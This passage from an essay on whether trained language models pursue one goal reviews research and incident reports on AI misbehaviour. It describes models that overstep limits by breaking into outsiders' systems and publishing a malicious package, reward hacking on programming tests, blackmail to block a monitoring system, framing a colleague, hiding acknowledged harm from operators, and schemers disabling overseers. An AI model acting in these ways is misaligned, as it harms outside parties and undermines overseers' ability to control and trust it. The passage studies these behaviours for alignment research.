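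*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks, can take a model beyond its original capacity. To see why a progression might matter, suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so it will almost never earn a reward. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the long one 35% of the time.

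Whether that ability is new depends on how we define "new". The original model had a nonzero probability of producing the successful solution, but nobody could have found it by sampling, and the model would have failed every attempt in a test of a few hundred. It is a weak claim to say that the original model could have written a long solution, and agents' tasks can involve hundreds of steps.

OpenAI's position is close to Yue and colleagues'. Its essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as the source of new capabilities, and later methods as ways to draw them out. Yet the essay also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without lowering its prediction loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same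 loss in OpenAI's figures. He concluded that almost all of the company's progress between them came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, which may distort the comparison a little. Prediction improved rapidly again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Those years show that later training can turn a model that is good at conversation into a far more capable one. They don't show that this training created the underlying skills, because a model may already have an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts, which is useless to most people until training makes it dependable. Training probably both creates new skills and makes existing ones dependable, in proportions that depend on how far the training tasks lie beyond what the model can already do. If it only made existing skills dependable, Ruthenis's argument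 would be weaker but would still have some support. Rewards could still determine what the machinery is habitually used for, although they came too late to explain why it exists.

It is getting harder to defend the single-goal claim by saying that it doesn't cover these systems because none of them is an AGI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from the evaluation organisation METR that public models are quickly getting better at the kinds of work AI research involves, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

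Models' abilities remain uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. In a breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An agent that could generate equally good heuristics for any subgoal wouldn't show such a gap, though some of it may be due to differences in task difficulty.

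### Training towards a written description

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first released its version, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models towards this description and evaluates them against it. This is the strongest candidate in language-model training for a process that aims at a proxy for approved values, because the reward depends on whether a response is the kind the developer wants rather than on whether an answer is correct.

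But the document doesn't describe a wrapper-mind. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. Models should instead follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. A few hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb, apply whatever anyone asks. Most of the others are defaults, so a model shouldn't normally be abusive but can insult a user who asks for a roast.

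OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. This is Ruthenis's problem of the unfamiliar situation, and OpenAI's answer is to give the model values that are more general than a list of rules.

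CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's update with Anthropic's use of a written constitution to guide its model, Claude. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz considers it an important difference that the Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Mowshowitz thinks the October update widened this gap by removing sections that asked the model to love humanity and be curious.

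Both documents are relevant to the single-goal claim when it is read as a claim about designers' intentions. The commenter saw no good basis for guessing what the builders of AGI would intend. We now know what some of them intend, and it only partly matches what Ruthenis expected. Being faithful to human intent is a context-independent aim, since it applies to every request. But what it requires changes with each user, and it comes with other values that can conflict with it. Good character is also supposed to hold in every situation, but a person of good character has many goals.

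OpenAI doesn't assume that its models fully match the document. Training may lag behind revisions or accidentally teach something inconsistent with them, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent did.

It is harder to tell whether this training adds to a model's abilities or reduces them. R1's last step combined preference scores with further reasoning training, so its results don't show the effect of either alone. The survey of post-training methods says that preference scores were feasible there only because the model's reasoning was already solid, which suggests that using them earlier would have caused problems. The Model Spec asks models to favour reversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises, and OpenAI recognises that they must balance this against finishing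 quickly and effectively. An agent that stops to ask permission may complete fewer tasks in an hour without being less able.

Value training could also improve an agent's abilities, since an agent that understands what someone meant will waste less effort following their words too literally. A fair test would give the value training to only one of two copies of a model, then compare the copies on tasks that neither would refuse.

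Some good conduct doesn't need separate training. OpenAI's Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering calculation problems, but OpenAI says that its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also argues that a more capable model can solve a mathematical problem without detailed rules, but that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs it should make between people's interests.

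### What the 2022 arguments left out

Ruthenis usually imagined a network that starts from random weights, with one reward shaping both its problem-solving and its goal. The hull-plates argument relied on this setup, because training would reinforce each gain in power only after the goal had become more accurate. Language models have become enormously more powerful through training on measures that have little to do with the goals their developers intend for them. GPT-4 didn't need a more accurate representation of human welfare than GPT-3.5 to predict code better. On the necessity reading, then, the single-goal claim fails if "approved values" means what the trainers want the agent to care about. It survives if the phrase means whatever training reinforces, but then accurate prediction and a passed test both qualify, and the claim gives developers very little guidance about what to reward.

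The commenter imagined an agent that pursued goals from the start and became more able because ability helped it succeed. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from records of people's efforts, and the training that makes it an agent uses ready-made tasks and automatic checks. The commenter was right that designers wouldn't have to reward each part of good thinking separately. This was mainly because an enormous amount of text already contained examples of good thinking, and neither side had given text such a role.

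This order of training could change. Agentic CPT, another project in the survey of environments, turns pages from Wikipedia and the wider web into interactive environments for continued pretraining, so models may start acting much earlier in training. OpenAI is exploring new ways to teach its five values. If developers also taught values while a model was acquiring most of its abilities, its goals and abilities would develop together, and Ruthenis's account would fit language models considerably better than it does now.

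## Whether trained language models pursue one goal across contexts

A model that got most of its abilities from text could still end up with a single goal. Researchers can test the drift claim's predictions about finished models.

### What each side predicts

If Ruthenis is right, a capable language model will mainly pursue one close proxy for what its training reinforced, such as "produce whatever the checker would pass", whether it is repairing software, chatting about a fishing trip or managing investments. If the commenter is right, the model's goal should change with the situation, even though its general skills stay the same.

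The single-goal claim would be stronger if a model's ranking of outcomes stayed the same across unrelated situations and when the questions were reworded, especially if what training rewarded came top. Mistakes that always lean the same way would also support the claim. Aims that appear and disappear with cues irrelevant to the supposed goal would support the commenter's view.

Neither consistent nor erratic behavior is conclusive evidence about whether an agent has a single goal. Brown and Young's maze agents ranked objects consistently, but they may have had several preferences rather than one goal. A beginner at chess makes erratic moves while wanting only to win.

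### Asking models to choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked directly for a ranking of possible events. They wrote 500 short descriptions of such events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of descriptions to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and presented every pair in both orders because models sometimes favour one letter.

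Next, they looked for a set of values that would explain the answers:

chance of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

Here μ is the average value that the model gives an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. For example, if a horse is worth 1.0 and a kayak 0.5, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the horse about 69% of the time.

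The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences, such as preferring a horse to a kayak, a kayak to a parrot and a parrot to a horse. Answering all three questions by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched their top-ranked option over 60% of the time. The rankings were therefore connected to other answers, but they failed to predict many of them, and the experiment did not test the models' actions.

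These results support the part of Ruthenis's prediction about structure better than the part about direction. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It is hard to think of a reward that would have taught it these preferences. Larger models also had rankings more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, the rankings may come more from that text than from what later training rewarded.

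A little training can also change the rankings. The researchers trained a small model on about 10,000 choices to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%, while the share of open-ended answers that matched its ranking fell only from 37% to 30%. A ranking that so little training can replace doesn't look much like a goal that all the model's problem-solving machinery developed to serve. But this model was small, and larger ones were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed.

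### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the rankings depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed questions in the middle of long records of programming work. They checked two models, GPT-4o and a smaller version, and each model's rankings stayed highly correlated across these changes.

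Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of average human answers across 15 countries).

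They also had models compare job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express contrasting cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Some preferences changed when a model had to give reasons first, or when the prompt called it a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

In their most direct reply to *Utility Engineering*, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. When it had to favour one side, it ranked the countries unequally, much as before, but it chose "no preference" for every pair once they added a neutral option.

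Because a model without a preference may always answer "A", Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, which turned such answers into an even split. But this doesn't remove a slight leaning that the model would ignore if it could answer "no preference". On the other hand, GPT-4o may choose "no preference" because its developers trained it to speak of human lives as equal, in which case we can't infer from that answer what would guide it in an emergency. Either way, GPT-4o's forced-choice ranking doesn't determine its answer once it has a third option, so the ranking isn't a goal that governs every context.

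The two sets of results are compatible. A ranking based on thousands of answers can be stable even if individual answers change with the format. But an agent acts on individual decisions. If rewording a request can reverse one of them, a stable average offers limited reassurance about what the agent will do and limited evidence that one goal directs it.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Another way to look for a goal is to study errors. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas an agent that has no steady aim, or can't keep to one, should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these kinds of error using a standard formula:

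error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average attempt is from the target, and variance measures how much the attempts differ from each other. Suppose a boat should stop at a buoy, and we record how many metres past it the boat stops in four attempts:

| Agent | Metres past the buoy | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
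| Mixed | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Erratic | −4, 4, −4, 4 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

A model that behaves consistently across contexts might be pursuing a wrong goal that has so far led to the same behavior as the intended one. If a model behaves erratically, nobody could infer a particular wrong goal from its behavior.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models attempted most tasks at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

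Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up a substantially larger share of their error. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and sometimes less so, although that trend was noisy.

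In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved at aiming for the right target faster than at pursuing it consistently. This is roughly the opposite of a powerful agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

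This is evidence against current models pursuing any one thing relentlessly, but it is weaker evidence about how many aims they have. If a model gives five different answers to a physics question, it probably lacks the knowledge to answer it, and it may have been aiming for the correct answer every time. The tasks also had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing for them. Ruthenis's prediction matters most where training rewards the wrong thing. In that case, Hägele and colleagues worry that the resulting consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

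Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a system could behave over time optimise a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect a model to optimise one without considerable effort. But only a tiny fraction of possible systems write working software, and developers have put in the effort to produce those. The argument shows that a single goal needs an explanation, and Ruthenis had already proposed pressure from training as that explanation.

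### What happens when training rewards cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted, as the CoastRunners boat did by circling. A language model can do this in a programming task by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Researchers can use reward hacking to test the single-goal claim because they know what training reinforced and can see what else changes in the model.

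In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models with reinforcement learning in programming environments that had loopholes. Jose and Stastny write in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that models that learned to exploit the loopholes also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims. The loopholes let models earn reward by cheating on programming tests, which requires none of these other behaviors.

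MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed how the instructions described the cheating. When a prompt presented it as acceptable during training, the models still learned to cheat but didn't become broadly misaligned. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies they tried at keeping cheating from leading to broader misalignment.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about possible cheats. Afterwards, they put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to give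 it more money to trade.

Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where a model never discovered cheating. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, in a separate replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested. The prompts work in some settings, but we can't yet assume that they work in general.

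### A goal, a self-image or a set of habits

A goal of passing tests would explain why these models cheated on tests, but not why they framed a colleague, which doesn't make any test pass. The models with an inoculation prompt were also rewarded for cheating, but their misconduct didn't spread. A theory that predicts an agent's goal from the rewarded behaviour alone can't explain this difference.

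Ruthenis could reply that the prompt changes which goals fit the reward. A model that already has the goal of following instructions can cheat under an inoculation prompt without changing that goal, because the instructions permit cheating. Without the prompt, cheating goes against the instructions as the model interprets them, so training weakens that goal. This reply preserves the idea that training pushes goals towards what it rewards, but it makes the result depend on how the model interprets its own behaviour, which the reward function doesn't specify.

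Separate habits can't explain the spread either, because learning to end a program before its tests run doesn't teach a model to blackmail someone. A better explanation is that the model learns something like a self-image. In the text it learned from, people who cheat often do other bad things. A model trained on its own cheating may become more likely to act like that kind of person, and a prompt that makes the cheating acceptable breaks the connection between cheating and other bad behavior.

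Jose and Stastny tested whether they could prevent reward hacking from leading to misalignment. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its average misalignment scores in different runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

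However, the documents could create a new association. When Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. The researchers concluded that adding an association is easier than overriding an existing one. So if a self-image explains why misconduct spreads, it must be a deeper network of associations, which can differ from how the model describes itself.

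That self-image may also appear only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

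The effect was stronger with computer code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to answer in a template that looked like code, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22%. Further training on 10,000 examples of good conduct didn't fully remove the problem.

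Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness. They prevented misconduct in ordinary conversation, but a prompt that looked similar could trigger it again, even if it meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models learn "conditional personas" as well as unconditional ones.

This is close to what the commenter would predict. A wish to harm people doesn't become more useful when an answer has to look like code, so the format must be activating something the model learned in that context. The models in these experiments learned by imitation rather than reward, and in their data context was an excellent clue to which behaviour to copy. Ruthenis's argument concerns training in which such local rules stop working. But the misconduct went well beyond poisoned recipes and insecure code, so a persona that appears only in certain contexts can still misbehave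 in many ways.

### Pressing on with a task

Experiments like these use questions and short scenarios. Evidence about models that worked on one task for many hours comes from a series of incidents at Anthropic, which the company analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

Four Claude models each took part in a security exercise to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. All four broke into outsiders' systems. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

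The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository so that its target might install it. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. To test whether it could have identified the system as real, Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly described only 1% that way.

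Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that its target might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger signs that the target was real raised that share to about 88%, but Mythos 5 went ahead about as often as before. It always abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that a system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

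Mythos 5 pursued its task through more than 1,800 actions and many subgoals, which fits Ruthenis's picture of a general problem-solver serving one aim. This also qualifies *The Hot Mess of AI*, because a model can be inconsistent in its answers and still pursue a task for a very long time. But Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other models and no attempt to evade oversight. The aim came from the instructions, so a different prompt would have given the model a different aim.

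In some of the replays, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it should touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, even though the task's limits were the same. Anthropic calls this drop a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The drop makes it less convincing that the model has one constant goal of completing whatever task it has, because an agent with one settled goal should follow a limit just as reliably three turns later, unless it has forgotten the limit.

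The other models' behavior also depended on more than the task. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real but treated the attack as authorized. In replays, signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate of further contact with its systems from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading. An unreleased research model whose target had shut down kept looking for it and attacked other systems. When Anthropic replayed that moment and offered a way to end the task without penalty, the model ended it within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up unprompted, but the command didn't work.

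The research model's willingness to stop has two plausible explanations. Its goals may have included the interests of outsiders as well as the task, or its goal may have been a good assessment, which no longer required finishing the task. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the offer removed the penalty and gave permission to stop at the same time.

The incidents look rather like the stage in Ruthenis's *Value Formation* where learned heuristics can bias an agent's general reasoning. Mythos 5 reasoned skilfully, but it seems to have reached conclusions that let it continue what it was doing. Ruthenis would expect further training to replace this arrangement with a more unified one, though we can't tell from the incidents whether it would.

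Anthropic compared models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was fake. Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it found that adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced such reasoning in a separate test. This agrees with the drift claim to the extent that further, more varied training brought behaviour closer to what the developers wanted.

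Reward hacking may again have played a part. None of the eight production models tested carried out a simulated attack on another company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This resembles the spread of misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues found. Here, though, the misconduct was a means to the assigned task, so a general motive to get the desired result by any available route would also explain it.

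### Which motivations training favours

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model offers a way to compare these explanations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives names to the main kinds of motivation that training might favour, which relate to the two predictions as follows:

| Candidate | What it wants | Relation to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or continued influence, for its own sake | One goal, close to what training selects for |
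| Schemer | Long-term power, as a means to almost any goal | One goal, possibly far from what training rewards |
| Kludge | A mixture of proxies that worked on the training tasks | Many goals, as the commenter expected |

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge may all exploit a loophole in a test. The fitness-seeker does so to get the reward, the schemer so that training won't change its real goal, and the kludge because it has come to like making tests pass. They differ when a new opportunity appears, such as a chance to safely disable their overseers. A schemer would have a reason to take it, while a kludge that likes passing tests probably wouldn't consider it.

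Frequent reward hacking doesn't by itself show that a model has reward as its goal. A capable model with that goal would look for creative ways to get reward in any new environment, whereas a model that has only learned a patchwork of behaviors suited to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue a highly unfamiliar strategy competently.

No candidate fits all the evidence easily. Jose and Stastny's models seem too broadly misaligned for a kludge made only of programming tricks, although a kludge could include a tendency to play a certain kind of character. A schemer might well frame a colleague to gain influence, but a training prompt that called cheating acceptable would give it no reason to do so less often. Mythos 5's persistence suggests a broad motive to finish the current task, which is close to fitness-seeking because finishing tasks usually earns reward. But a fitness-seeker would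 need some reason to keep going after breaking the rules of the exercise, such as a belief that the assessors would check only whether it found the hidden text.

Scheming is the hardest to rule out by observing behaviour, since a good schemer would hide it. Anthropic found one small sign that Mythos 5 adjusted what it told people. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when it believed its operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. This is some evidence of concealment, but not of a long-term plan.

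Most of these studies treat a model's motivations as fixed once training ends. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that motivations will increasingly change during use, as systems gain better memory, keep learning and communicate with copies of themselves. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than directly from natural selection, and something similar could happen to AI systems once they are stable enough to pass ideas on. For now, they tend to become unreliable during very long tasks because their errors accumulate. If developers fix that, a model could acquire new aims after release, or combine its existing ones into a single goal, without further reward from its trainers.
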